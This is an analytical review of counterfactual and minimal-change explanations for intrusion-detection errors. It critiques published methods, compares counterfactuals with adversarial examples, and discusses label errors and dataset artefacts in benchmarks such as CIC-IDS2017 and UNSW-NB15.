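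The methods also did not all explain the same model. On UNSW-NB15, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 85.8% to 89.1%, and VCNet's classifier had a different architecture. These differences are too small to account for validity scores of 0 and 1.

### Why gradient search may have failed

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested gradient search from the same library, CARLA, on census and credit data, and it succeeded on every record in three of four settings. In the fourth, a neural network for the census data, it succeeded on half of the records and took 15.7 seconds on average. In the intrusion study, it failed on nearly all records in 0.04 seconds or less. A search that has trouble reaching the boundary should run until it hits its time or step limit, so these quick failures suggest that it stopped early.

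The result for FACE is a stronger clue. FACE returns only observed records of the desired class, so a validity of 0 should be impossible if the method and the evaluation use the same desired class. Yet FACE succeeded on none of the records in the intrusion study, where it changed exactly one feature on average, compared with at least 94% of records in the CARLA benchmark.

The class labels might explain both results. Pawelczyk and colleagues define class 1 as the desirable outcome, and a tutorial in CARLA's documentation generates counterfactuals for records with a negative label. In the published example from the intrusion study, 1 means attack. If nobody swapped the labels, FACE would have searched the attack class for a nearby record and found an almost identical attack. Gradient search would have met its target at the start and stopped.

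This is an inference, and some results don't fit it easily. DiCE also came from CARLA, but it reached the benign class for nearly every record in two datasets, so its target must have been correct for those datasets. Gradient search changed 33 features on CIC-IDS2017, which is odd for a search that stops immediately, unless most of those changes were rounding errors.

Poor tuning is another possibility. If the weight on the class term is too small, every record stops short of the boundary, as the script's record did with $\alpha = 1$. Alibi, another library with a gradient search of this kind, starts with a weight of 0.1 on the distance and adjusts it over several rounds. A fixed weight that suits loan applications may be wrong for flow records. The detector could also have been so confident that its gradients vanished, since training ran for 600 passes on two of the datasets.

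Galwaduge and Samarabandu conclude that methods designed for loan applicants may not suit a domain as complex as intrusion detection. They may be right, but their results for gradient search and FACE are weak evidence for this, and weaker still for the method of Marino and colleagues, which they did not test. Recording the attack probability at each step of the search could help find the cause of these results. If the probability rose or never changed, the likely cause would be the labels. If it fell but stopped above 0.5, the likely cause would be the weight.

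### Rules for filtering attacks

Galwaduge and Samarabandu also turn many counterfactuals into a few rules. They remove one kind of attack from the training data, so that it is new to the detector, and generate counterfactuals for records of that attack. They then train a decision tree to separate the attack records from their counterfactuals, and use the paths to leaves that are more than 90% benign as the rules.

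One rule for LDAP floods, which abuse directory servers to overwhelm a target, requires a forward header length of at most 205, at least one ACK flag, no CWE flag and a protocol number above 3 but no higher than 11. TCP is the only protocol in this dataset within that range, and LDAP floods of this kind usually use UDP. A filter that blocked all traffic outside the rule would therefore stop the flood, but it would also block ordinary domain name lookups over UDP.

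According to the abstract, the rules can "effectively filter out incoming attack queries", but testing this is described as out of scope in the discussion and left to future work in the conclusion. The evidence consists of sample rules and a comparison with SHAP rankings. No experiment applies the rules to traffic and counts the attacks they stop or the benign connections they block.

Such an experiment matters because the tree never sees real benign traffic, only attacks and generated records, some of which are impossible. The five published examples share the same impossible packet rate, so a rule based on it would separate them perfectly from the original record but might be useless on a network. Galwaduge and Samarabandu also derived rules from real benign records and found them too generic, with conditions on packet gaps and lengths that could apply to many floods. Those rules could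 still filter traffic better than the counterfactual ones. The researchers see an advantage in counterfactual rules not needing access to the training data, but the diffusion model was trained on that data.

### An energy-based search

Gradient search can also fail by stopping at a local minimum. Evangelatos, Veroni and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations*, address this with ideas from statistical physics. They give each change $r$ an energy,

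$$E(r) = \lVert r \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_{i \in V} w_i |r_i| + \mu\,|f(x_0+r) - c|,$$

where $V$ is a set of security-critical features, $w_i$ the cost of changing each one, and $c$ the output at which the class switches. Small changes that reach the boundary have low energy. The search is a form of simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a step that makes things worse. A step that raises the objective by $\Delta$ goes ahead with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$. For $\Delta = 0.5$, this is 95% when $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.7% when $\beta = 10$. Raising $\beta$ gradually therefore lets the search roam first and settle later.

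The published algorithm may not escape local minima, though. Annealing normally proposes random steps, but this algorithm proposes gradient steps. At a local minimum the gradient is zero, so the search stays where it is. The objective also subtracts an entropy term, $S/\beta$, to encourage exploration. The paper defines $S$ as an integral over all possible changes, so for a given $\beta$ it has the same value for every candidate and cannot affect which is best. Random errors in estimating its gradient might accidentally move the search out of a local minimum.

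Evangelatos and colleagues tested the method on alerts from Internet of Things (IoT) devices, such as networked sensors. For one alert, they list the original values beside the counterfactuals. Packet loss is 12.3% in the original and 12.3 ± 0.02 in the counterfactual, and CPU usage is 85% and 85 ± 0.01. All the legible entries follow this pattern, including an encryption flag of 0 ± 0.022. Either the record was already almost on the decision boundary, so that changes this small cleared the alert, or the figures only show variation between runs and the table doesn't show what changed.

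The researchers report no validity rate. The algorithm stops when the output is within a tolerance above or below $c$, so some results might still be alerts. They conclude that the method outperforms LIME and gradient search, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because LIME isn't designed to produce counterfactuals and, without validity rates, readers can't tell how often any of the methods succeeded.

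### Starting from a known error

Galwaduge and Samarabandu describe their inputs both as records classified as attacks and as attack records from the test data, and give no separate results for false alarms. They consider the 2018 method limited because it analyses only known misclassifications. The same search can be used whether or not a record is known to be misclassified, since only the desired class has to be set. But knowing that a record is an error affects which search is useful.

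For a correct alert, a counterfactual far from the original may be acceptable, because the analyst wants to know how the attack differs from normal traffic. A false alarm is already normal traffic, though perhaps unusual. A generator that has learned typical benign records might change 18 features to turn the monitoring script into a web visit. The analyst already knows that the script is not a web visit, and so many changes would hide the two or three values that set off the alert. Sparsity therefore matters more for errors, and plausibility should be judged against similar benign traffic, such as other automated checks.

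Explaining a missed attack requires a search in the other direction, from benign to attack. VCNet and TabDiff could do this with the opposite label, but the 2025 study did not try it. The study also used a single attack class, which would be too coarse for a detector that distinguishes several kinds. A generator given only the label "attack" might turn a missed flood into a port scan, which the detector would catch for different reasons. A generator also needs enough examples of each kind of attack to learn from, and some kinds are rare.

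### A normal reference for an anomaly

Some detectors learn from normal traffic alone and have no attack class at all. Kitsune, for example, uses autoencoders to reconstruct a record of more than 100 traffic statistics and raises an alert if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAID*, explain such alerts by searching for a nearby reference that the detector accepts as normal. The difference between the two shows why the anomaly did not pass as normal. If $x_0$ is the anomaly, $\hat{x}$ the reference, $e$ the reconstruction error and $\tau$ the threshold, the problem is

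$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; \lVert \hat{x}-x_0 \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert \hat{x}-x_0 \rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad e(\hat{x}) < \tau, \quad \hat{x} \in [0,1]^N.$$

This objective resembles the 2018 one, but it uses a threshold in place of the class condition and also penalizes the number of changed features. DeepAID replaces the threshold condition with the penalty $\max(0, e(\hat{x}) - (\tau - \epsilon))$. With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.10 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an error of 0.35 gives a penalty of 0.26. The penalty falls to zero once the error reaches 0.09, and after that nothing pushes the reference to become more normal. A smooth function keeps the features within their range, as in one of the attacks by Carlini and Wagner.

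DeepAID limits the number of changed features by repeated resetting:

1. Start at the anomaly, with a little random noise if desired.
2. Take a gradient step on the penalty and the distance.
3. Multiply each feature's gradient by its value to estimate its influence.
4. Keep the most influential feature's new value and reset the others to the anomaly's values.
5. Repeat, by default 20 times.

To limit the explanation to $K$ features, DeepAID sums the influence scores over all rounds, keeps the top $K$ changes and undoes the rest. Undoing changes can push the error back above the threshold, so the final record needs another check. Han and colleagues used this check to compare methods, measuring the share of anomalies that became normal after each method's chosen changes. With a tenth of the features, DeepAID's share was more than 50% above those of the other methods.

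One of those methods took a reference from the training data and did poorly when limited to a few features. A real record is normal because of its combination of values, so copying only three of them into an anomaly may not make the anomaly normal. FACE would have the same problem if an analyst saw only some of the differences between the original record and the one at the end of the path.

DeepAID has no natural way to explain a missed attack. The attack's reconstruction error is already below the threshold, so the penalty is zero and the search returns the attack itself as the reference. Searching for a record with a higher error would not help much, because almost any absurd value raises the error, and the result would be a strange record that need not resemble an attack.

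Han and colleagues examined false alarms that Kitsune had raised with extremely high reconstruction errors. For one of these, the five features in the explanation were all covariances or correlation coefficients of packet lengths. Two correlations had values of about $10^{28}$, compared with 1 in the reference, although a correlation can never exceed 1. After checking the original traffic, the researchers suspected the code that computes the features and found that it approximated these statistics. With exact calculations, false alarms fell from 1,556 to 79, while correct detections fell only from 66,597 to 66,476.

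The explanation led them to the right features, but they had to read the code to find the fault. A simple check that every correlation lies between −1 and 1 would also have exposed it.

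## Whether a minimal change explains the error

Marino and colleagues write that the changed features "explain the reason for the misclassification". This conclusion rests on an argument that they leave implicit:

1. With the change, the model assigns the record to its true class.
2. No smaller change achieves this.
3. Therefore, the changed features are the reason for the error.

The premises are about which outputs the model gives for which records, so a conclusion about why an error occurred does not follow from them without further assumptions.

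### From a corrected output to a reason

Anyone with access to the model can check the first premise by running the modified record through it. A correct output shows that the whole change is enough to correct the error, but some parts may do nothing. If a search changes 18 features when two would have been enough, the other 16 still look like reasons for the error. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of a loan applicant who is shown an alternative application in which their gender also differs. The applicant will think gender mattered even though the model ignores it.

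For many distances, every part of a minimal change is necessary, given the others. Suppose $Q$ is diagonal and someone undoes the change to one feature. The result is closer to the original record, so the model must still misclassify it, or the change would not have been minimal. For the monitoring script and the three-feature linear detector, undoing the small change to login is enough to bring the alert back.

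This reasoning fails under L∞ and the inverse covariance distance, where even a feature that the detector ignores can change. It also fails if the search stops before reaching the true minimum.

Even an exact minimal change can omit half of the reason for an alert. Suppose a detector raises an alert when a record's count exceeds 50 and its duration is below one second. The script's record, with a count of 60 and a duration of 0, meets both conditions. With the standard deviations used earlier, lowering the count to 50 is a change of 0.27, while raising the duration to one second is a change of 0.11. The minimal change therefore includes only duration, and an analyst would not learn from it that the alert also required the high count. If the rule used "or" instead of "and", the minimal change would include both features, even though either one alone would have triggered the alert.

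A feature can therefore matter to an error without appearing in the minimal change. Because the search never changed the protocol, Marino and colleagues inferred that it was irrelevant. That conclusion would not follow even if the encoding had treated protocols and services alike.

The premises do support a narrower claim, about what would have been enough for the model to output "benign" instead of "DoS". People often explain things this way. In a survey cited in Browne and Swift's *Semantics and explanation* (2020), Tim Miller concluded that explanations compare an event with something that did not happen and select a few causes from many. Freiesleben traces the idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened in the closest possible world without the other. Lewis admitted that the notion of closeness was the weak point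 of his theory, and the distance measure has the same role as closeness in a search for a modified record.

### Several minimal changes for one record

Earlier, five distances gave five different changes to the script, and nothing in the detector determines which distance is right. The explanation also depends on the algorithm. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the explanations that ten counterfactual algorithms returned for a single record, and they vary widely.

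Some of the variation comes from biases in the algorithms rather than from the model. *TABCF* (2024) compared five methods on five datasets and found that the four older ones tended to change numerical features more than categorical ones. DiCE, for example, changed 85% of the numerical features and 18% of the categorical ones. The paper's own method was similar, at 83% and 27%. An analyst who used either method on flow records might see many more changes to durations and byte counts than to services, even if the detector relied mainly on the service.

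Freiesleben points out that several records can also be equally close under one distance, that the resulting explanations are often incompatible, and that nobody has settled how to handle this. But the explanations conflict only if each is supposed to give *the* reason for the alert. Lowering the script's count would have prevented the alert, and so would raising its duration. The existence of rival explanations therefore refutes the conclusion as Marino and colleagues word it, but not the narrower claim.

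Wachter and colleagues accept that the closest counterfactual has rivals, and suggest that several varied counterfactuals may help people more. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) likewise favours collecting counterfactuals from several good methods. People could then weigh the criteria themselves and, for example, accept a larger change that involves fewer features.

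However, someone still has to decide which explanations to show. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* warns that providers will choose whichever explanation suits their interests. A company selling a detector could show that a change in count would have corrected a false alarm, and so blame the customer's unusual script. A change of service would also have corrected it, and this equally true explanation would have exposed a crude rule in the detector. Choosing the distance before looking at any errors would remove much of the freedom to pick a convenient explanation.

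### Are these just adversarial examples?

Browne and Swift hold that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, because both are found by searching for the input closest to the original that changes the output. Yet a counterfactual about income seems to explain a refused loan, while an adversarial image explains nothing to most people. Wachter and colleagues attributed this difference to unsuitable measures of distance and impossible inputs. Browne and Swift reject the first suggestion because changing a single pixel can deceive an image classifier, so a sparse change is not automatically an explanation. They reject the second because adversarial images still work after someone prints and photographs them, so they are not impossible inputs.

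In their view, the difference is what the changed numbers mean to people. Income means something to a loan applicant, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to someone who asks why a model classified a picture as a building. By this standard, changes to flow records can mostly serve as explanations, because analysts are familiar with count, duration and service. Some columns are more like pixels, though, since few analysts could say what a slightly lower covariance of packet lengths implies about a connection.

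Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. He imagines a classifier that is always right. One can still find the nearest image of a 9 to a given image of a 3, and that image is a counterfactual. It is not an adversarial example, because the classifier labels it correctly. He concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. He also requires a counterfactual to be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only has to lie within a chosen distance $\epsilon$.

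Freiesleben doesn't think meaning can separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, because attackers also change meaningful features. In his loan example, an applicant gets the money by claiming two more pets than she has. This is a good objection to defining the difference by meaning. But it doesn't refute Browne and Swift's point about explanation, since a change can meet Freiesleben's definition of a counterfactual and still not help an analyst understand the error.

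Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the methods instead of the concepts. For a linear score, they bound the distance between the results of Wachter and colleagues' search and DeepFool by

$$\left\lVert \left(I - \frac{ww^T}{\lambda + \lVert w \rVert^2}\right)\frac{s - f(x_0)}{\lambda} + \frac{f(x_0)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,I \right\rVert \, \lVert w \rVert.$$

The bound is too loose to show much similarity. For the script, with $s = 0$ and $\lambda = 2$, the two changes point in the same direction and have lengths of 0.61 and 0.82, so the gap is 0.20. The bound is 1.63, but two changes of these lengths can be at most 1.43 apart, even if they point in opposite directions. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the gap disappears while the bound grows without limit. Both the bound and the gap shrink as the record approaches the decision boundary, which agrees with their observation that the methods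 give more similar results there.

Their experiments on income and criminal justice data are more informative. They compared gradient searches with searches among the codes of a generative model. Each group included one method designed for explanation and at least one designed for attack. On neural networks, the average rank correlation between an explanation method's changes and an attack's changes was between 0.92 and 1.00 when both used the same kind of search, and between 0.63 and 0.74 when they did not. The similarity of the changes therefore depended more on the kind of search than on whether the methods were designed for explanation or attack. The experiments did not include network traffic.

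### Where the correction of an error belongs

Marino and colleagues start with a record the model misclassifies and look for a change that corrects the output. With two classes, a change that flips the output can have four results, depending on whether the original output was correct and whether the change preserves the record's true class.

| | Output before | Output after | True class |
|---|---|---|---|
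| Deceiving the detector | right | wrong | same |
| Turning an attack into harmless traffic | right | right | different |
| Correcting an error | wrong | right | same |
| Replacing one error with another | wrong | wrong | different |

In Freiesleben's terms, a successful correction is a counterfactual aimed at a particular class. It is not an adversarial example as long as the change preserves the record's true class, because the model then classifies the modified record correctly. The optimisation problem requires the model to output the *original* record's true class, but it does not require the modified record to still belong to that class.

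Suppose an attacker holds 30 connections open for ten minutes each to exhaust a server, and the detector misses the attack because it associates long connections with harmless traffic. The nearest record that the detector classifies as an attack might have the same 30 connections but a duration of one second. Thirty connections that brief would not exhaust the server, so the modified record is a false alarm. Under Freiesleben's definition, it is an adversarial example if it is close enough to the original. The minimal change shows how the detector treats duration, but not how it could have recognised this attack. Someone who knows the traffic has to check for such cases, because the detector's output makes the change look successful.

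An impossible record can be a counterfactual, but the model's output for it is neither right nor wrong. Freiesleben notes that some inputs have no true class. Nobody can say, for example, whether a connection with a login flag of 0.09 is benign.

### Patterns without meaning for people

A minimal change can describe a model accurately and still be useless to an analyst. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers use any pattern that predicts the class, including patterns that people cannot perceive or interpret. They define a feature as any function $g$ of the input, scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the class $y$ is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when

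$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0,$$

and robustly useful when it still predicts the class after the worst permitted change to the input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. (The formal definition also excludes the borderline case of $\gamma = 0$.)

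To show that such features exist, they altered photographs slightly so that a standard network assigned each one to a new class, then labelled each photograph with that class. Nearly all of the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these photographs still achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs.

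Something similar could happen in an intrusion dataset. Suppose the program that generated the attacks produced packets of 765 bytes, while benign packets have 735 bytes and the two classes are equally common. If sizes are scaled so that 1,500 bytes equals 1, the values are 0.51 and 0.49, and the feature $g(x) = 100(x - 0.5)$ predicts the class perfectly, returning +1 for attacks and −1 for benign traffic. But if changes of up to 0.05 are allowed, $y\,g$ can fall from 1 to −4, so the feature is not robust.

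Standardising changes this result. The column's standard deviation is only 0.01, so moving from one class to the other takes a change of two standard deviations, which is not small. If changes are limited to half a standard deviation, $y\,g$ never falls below 0.5 and the same feature is robust. On standardised records, a non-robust feature is more likely to be a combination of columns, such as the difference between two that nearly always move together. A minimal change would then raise one column slightly and lower the other, and an analyst could learn little from either number.

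Ilyas and colleagues conclude that producing explanations that are both faithful to a model and meaningful to people requires attention to how the model was trained. Forcing explanations to look sensible hides patterns that the model uses. This is a problem for the generative methods, which favour realistic records and so could miss the small, odd change that corrects the error. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) uses the term "counterfactual faithfulness" to mean closeness to real, correctly classified data, not faithfulness to the model.

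Ilyas and colleagues drew their evidence from images, and they acknowledge that some adversarial examples have other causes. The patterns may also be less alien than they seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that, in one experiment, people guessed the computer's labels for most of the adversarial images at rates well above chance. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with patterns that people recognise, while others are artifacts of the dataset. The packet length of 765 bytes would be an artifact. Knowing about it would not help an analyst decide whether a particular connection was hostile, but the engineer who trained the detector would want to know about it.

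### Two criticisms from 2025

Galwaduge and Samarabandu criticise the 2018 method for not giving analysts meaningful or actionable alternatives, and for analysing only known misclassifications.

The criticism that the 2018 method's alternatives are less meaningful is partly fair. Marino and colleagues did not enforce protocol rules, and they mostly published averages, from which an analyst could not reconstruct an alternative connection. But their search does produce a complete alternative record for each error, with the same kinds of columns as the counterfactuals of Galwaduge and Samarabandu, whose published examples include impossible records. The 2018 method's alternatives are therefore no less meaningful in principle than those counterfactuals.

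Galwaduge and Samarabandu want explanations that analysts can turn into defences, such as a rule that filters out a flood. This makes sense for a correct alert, but after a false alarm there is no attack to filter, and after a missed attack analysts have no use for knowing how the attacker could have been easier to detect. Marino and colleagues wanted to help engineers debug the detector, so it is fair to judge their explanations by whether they do.

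The search for a minimal change does not require a known error, but Marino and colleagues need the true class to claim that the change explains one. Suppose an analyst has an uninvestigated DoS alert and computes the nearest record that the detector classifies as benign. If the connection was harmless, the change corrects a false alarm. If the connection was part of a flood and would still be part of one after the change, the same change shows how to evade the detector. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask how a decision maker could tell an adversarial attack from a counterfactual explanation. For an intrusion detector, this requires the true class, which analysts often lack for missed attacks.

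### Tests for a particular explanation

Marino and colleagues did not test whether their explanations depend on the particular distance measure, trained network or record. Several tests could support or undermine an explanation such as "the model erred because of feature A".

An engineer can repeat the search with several reasonable distances. For the script, count falls under all five, but duration and login don't change under L1, so the evidence for count is stronger. Requiring agreement under every possible distance would be too strict, because for any feature that affects the score, some $Q$ puts nearly all of the change on that feature. Comparing the result with SHAP or LIME may not help much either. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that attribution methods also disagree with one another, perhaps more so for complex models.

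One can train ten detectors on the same data from different random starting weights and compare the minimal changes for those that make the same error. If the `count` feature appears in nearly all of these changes, the cause probably lies in the data. If it appears for only one detector, the explanation may still be true of that detector, but it concerns an accident of training. The similar charts for the linear model and the neural network in 2018 are weak evidence of such agreement because they show only averages. Agreement also doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful, since Ilyas and colleagues expect separately trained models to learn similar non-robust features.

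The most direct test is to change the feature and observe the output. The table gives the script's scores under the linear detector. The original score is 2, and the minimal change lowers it to 0.

| Feature | Score if only this feature changes | Score if all the others change |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Duration | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Login | 1.67 | 0.33 |

No single feature's change corrects the error. The change to count comes closest, and omitting it leaves the score furthest from benign. The right-hand column also provides a check on the search. A negative score there would mean that the detector outputs benign without that feature's change, so the full set of changes could not be minimal under a diagonal $Q$.

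Intervention can also test general claims, such as Marino and colleagues' conclusion that their classifier treats zero duration as suspicious. One could take correctly classified normal records with longer durations, set the duration to 0 and count how many become false alarms. If few did, zero duration would not be a sufficient explanation, though it might still contribute when combined with a high count or the "private" service. Such edits can create impossible records, so the test shows how the model responds to its inputs, not what would happen on a network.

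The script made 60 connections in two seconds, and the records of the last few are almost identical, so their explanations should be too. If the minimal change for one connection lowers the count and the change for the next raises the duration, the records probably lie about equally far from two parts of the decision boundary, and the analyst should see both changes. Running the search twice on the same record is a much weaker test, because a search without random steps always returns the same answer, even if it is wrong.

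All of these tests examine explanations of errors whose true cause is unknown. To find out how often the method is right, an engineer could create errors with a known cause, for instance by labelling as attacks all the normal training records that use the "private" service. A detector trained on this data should raise many false alarms on harmless "private" connections. The engineer could compare it with a detector trained on the correct labels to identify the false alarms that the relabelling caused, then count how many of those alarms have a minimal change that includes the service.

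## Finding the cause of an error and repairing the detector

Suppose the smallest change that corrects the monitoring script's false alarm lowers its count and raises its duration. The detector may classify the script as a flood for at least four reasons. Harmless scripts and floods may have the same values in every available feature. Someone may have labelled harmless connections as attacks in the training data. The floods in that data may share a trait unrelated to flooding, such as a default setting of the attack tool. Or the data may contain no monitoring scripts.

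Each cause needs a different repair, and an engineer can rarely identify the cause from a single minimal change. They can learn more by examining a group of errors with similar changes, along with nearby training records and the packets from which those records were derived.

### Classes that overlap in the available features

Where benign and attack records mix, any decision boundary has to pass between similar records. The errors there lie near the boundary, so small changes should be enough to correct them. Some false alarms would need a slightly lower count, and missed attacks nearby would need a slightly higher one. The mixed traits that Marino and colleagues saw in misclassified records are consistent with this overlap. But a network also makes errors on both sides of its boundary when it is undertrained or has learned from mislabelled records.

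Counting records with identical features shows how many errors no model could avoid. If 100 records have the same values and 70 of them are benign, every classifier gives all 100 the same output and makes at least 30 errors. If few other records have the same features as the misclassified ones, the engineer can train a larger network and see whether the errors on held-out data disappear.

When attacks and benign traffic really do overlap in the detector's features, the engineer needs to add features that separate them. Otherwise, the engineer can only choose between more missed attacks and more false alarms. For example, a computer infected with a bot may try to contact the attacker's server, which refuses the connection. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) argues that a detector that examines each flow in isolation cannot tell whether such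 a failed connection belongs to a larger attack. A count of refused connections to the same address over the past hour might help.

Classes can also overlap because of the dataset's design. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 65 attack classes in seven datasets. In UNSW-NB15, the three most common combinations of packet counts in the "Exploits" class also accounted for 40% of the "Shellcode" and "Reconnaissance" classes.

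They then repeated a test of a method for recognising a rarely seen kind of attack from 100 examples. On the original data, the method was 6 percentage points more accurate than a simple network. After they removed records that occurred in several classes and some suspiciously predictive features, the lead fell to 1.5 points. Training the simple network for longer eliminated the lead. The largest share of the overlap between classes came from attacks with no apparent effect, so new features might not have helped.

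### Wrong labels

Some apparent errors are correct predictions on mislabelled records. Such a record probably lies well inside the class that the detector gave it, so the detector is confident and the minimal change towards the labelled class is large. If harmless mail connections are labelled as attacks in the training data, the detector learns to flag mail, and the minimal changes for its false alarms tend to replace the mail service with another. Unfamiliar traffic can also cause confident errors, and an accident of the dataset can also cause consistent changes, so the engineer has to look at the packets to find out whether the labels are wrong.

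Engelen and colleagues found errors in how CIC-IDS2017 was labelled and how its traffic was split into flows. Its creators had labelled flows by address and time, so every flow between an attacker and a victim during an attack counted as hostile. The attacker's server had refused two out of three connections from infected computers, but these empty connections still had the bot label. CICFlowMeter, the tool that extracted the flows, also ended each TCP connection at the first packet with a FIN flag, although both sides have to send one. The leftover packets became separate flows with the same label as the original connection, and these flows made up 25.9% of the dataset.

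The researchers corrected the program, then relabelled attack flows that carried no data in the forward direction as "attempted". They exempted port scans, which do not need to send data. When they tested a random forest, they counted attempted attacks as benign.

| Attack | Flows, original | Flows, final | F1, original | F1, flows corrected | F1, also relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
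| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Slow HTTP flood | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The weighted average over all classes was 0.99 in every version, which hid these differences.

The final detector scored higher but caught fewer bot flows. The test set was a quarter of the data, so the original detector, with a recall of 0.45, caught about 220 of 489 bot flows, while the final one caught about 183 of 185. Most of the misses probably disappeared because the flows no longer counted as attacks. An engineer should run both detectors on the same corrected test set to see whether the detector improved or the test became easier.

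Before the relabelling, the detector had learned to recognise bots by RST packets, which abort a connection. The minimal changes needed for it to detect missed bots would probably have added such packets. This should make an engineer suspicious, because an aborted connection is a poor sign of a working bot. After the relabelling, the detector treated the absence of RST packets as an important sign of a bot. This may also be an artefact, since the relabelling had removed the refused connections from the bot class.

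Flood and colleagues automated part of the search for wrong labels. Their test compares each attack record with its four nearest neighbours and flags it if most of them belong to another class. It flagged 57% of the Shellcode records in UNSW-NB15 and 81% of the infiltration records in CIC-IDS2017. The test can also flag correctly labelled records if the classes really overlap, so they grouped the flows in each class by byte counts and destination port, and looked up an example from each group in the captured packets. They found that unrelated domain name lookups caused much of the overlap between Shellcode and benign traffic. An engineer could group false alarms in the same way and inspect a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

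They also examined the errors of LUCID, a neural network that detects floods with 99.7% accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 traffic. Most of the misclassified flows were failed attempts to open a TCP connection. After they removed these flows, a random forest with only three features made no errors, so the remaining task was trivial. Very few of the 38 papers they reviewed had examined misclassified records or raw packets.

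Liu, Engelen and colleagues studied errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022). But many recent datasets remain largely unknown and unanalysed, according to Goldschmidt and Chudá's *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025). An engineer who uses one of them cannot assume that someone has already checked its labels.

### Reliance on an accident of the dataset

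If a detector relies on a coincidence in its training data, the same feature should appear in nearly all the minimal changes for one kind of error, and changing that feature alone will often correct the error. But a real sign of an attack can produce the same pattern. For example, correcting most false DoS alarms may require lowering the connection count because floods have high counts. To distinguish the two cases, the engineer should ask whether an attacker could carry out the same attack with a different value. It also helps to check how common the value is in correctly classified traffic, as the zero durations in NSL-KDD showed.

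Flood and colleagues looked for such accidents by training random forests on one feature at a time. One feature was the initial window size, which a computer sends when it opens a TCP connection to limit how much data it is ready to receive. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, this feature alone was enough to identify floods from a tool called Hulk almost perfectly. CIC-IDS2017 also contains Hulk floods, but a random forest with the same feature recognised none of them. A second dataset can therefore reveal an accident that a held-out part of the first would not.

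They also recommend a test that resembles the search for minimal changes. They trained a random forest to recognise a web attack in an older dataset, ISCX 2012, which it did almost perfectly. Its most important features were the total bytes in each direction. Small, undirected changes to these totals quickly lowered its score, even though an attacker could make them without altering what the attack does. They concluded that the model had learned a shortcut. A search for minimal changes would find this kind of weakness more directly, because it moves towards the model's decision boundary.

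The usual repair is to remove the feature and retrain, but another feature may take its place. In CIC-IDS2017, most attacks came from outside the local network and benign traffic came from inside it, so the time-to-live (TTL) field, which falls by one at each router, separates the two well. nPrintML, a detector that uses every bit of the packet headers as a feature, reached an F1 of 0.999 on this dataset, partly by using TTL. After retraining with only the bits of TCP's options field, it still scored 0.990. But the version trained on all the header bits recognised none of 1,344 DoS flows from a university network.

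### Traffic unlike the training data

Far from the training data, a detector's boundary depends on how the model happens to extrapolate, so the minimal change can be large or small. It will probably vary if the engineer retrains the detector from different random starting weights. Overlap can also cause this variation, but the engineer can rule it out by measuring how far the errors lie from the training data. If 95% of correctly classified test records lie within 0.8 of their nearest training record, while the errors lie between 3 and 5 away, the errors are clearly unfamiliar. Faulty feature code can also make records look unfamiliar, as it did with Kitsune's impossible correlations, so the engineer should check for impossible values first.

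*CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) detects and explains records affected by concept drift, a change in traffic since training. An autoencoder learns a measure of distance, and CADE flags records that lie too far from the training data. Yang and colleagues report that it detects drift effectively and gives "semantically meaningful explanations".

In one test, the system was trained on benign traffic and two kinds of attack from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then tested on whether it flagged a third kind. Flood and colleagues noticed that the records included the time of each flow. Each attack in this dataset took place within a short period, so a new kind of attack also had new times. They repeated the test without the times, and also with corrected data. The table gives the F1 scores.

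| New attack | Original data | Original, no times | Corrected data | Corrected, no times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Hulk flood | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In Flood and colleagues' own figures, CADE detected two of the three attacks almost perfectly in the corrected data, even without the times. This contradicts their conclusion that performance was severely degraded in every setup except the original one. CADE scored low on these two attacks only when the data had both faulty labels and no times. It needed the times to detect password guessing, so an engineer reading an explanation of why it flagged this attack might have learned more about the experiment's schedule than about the attack.

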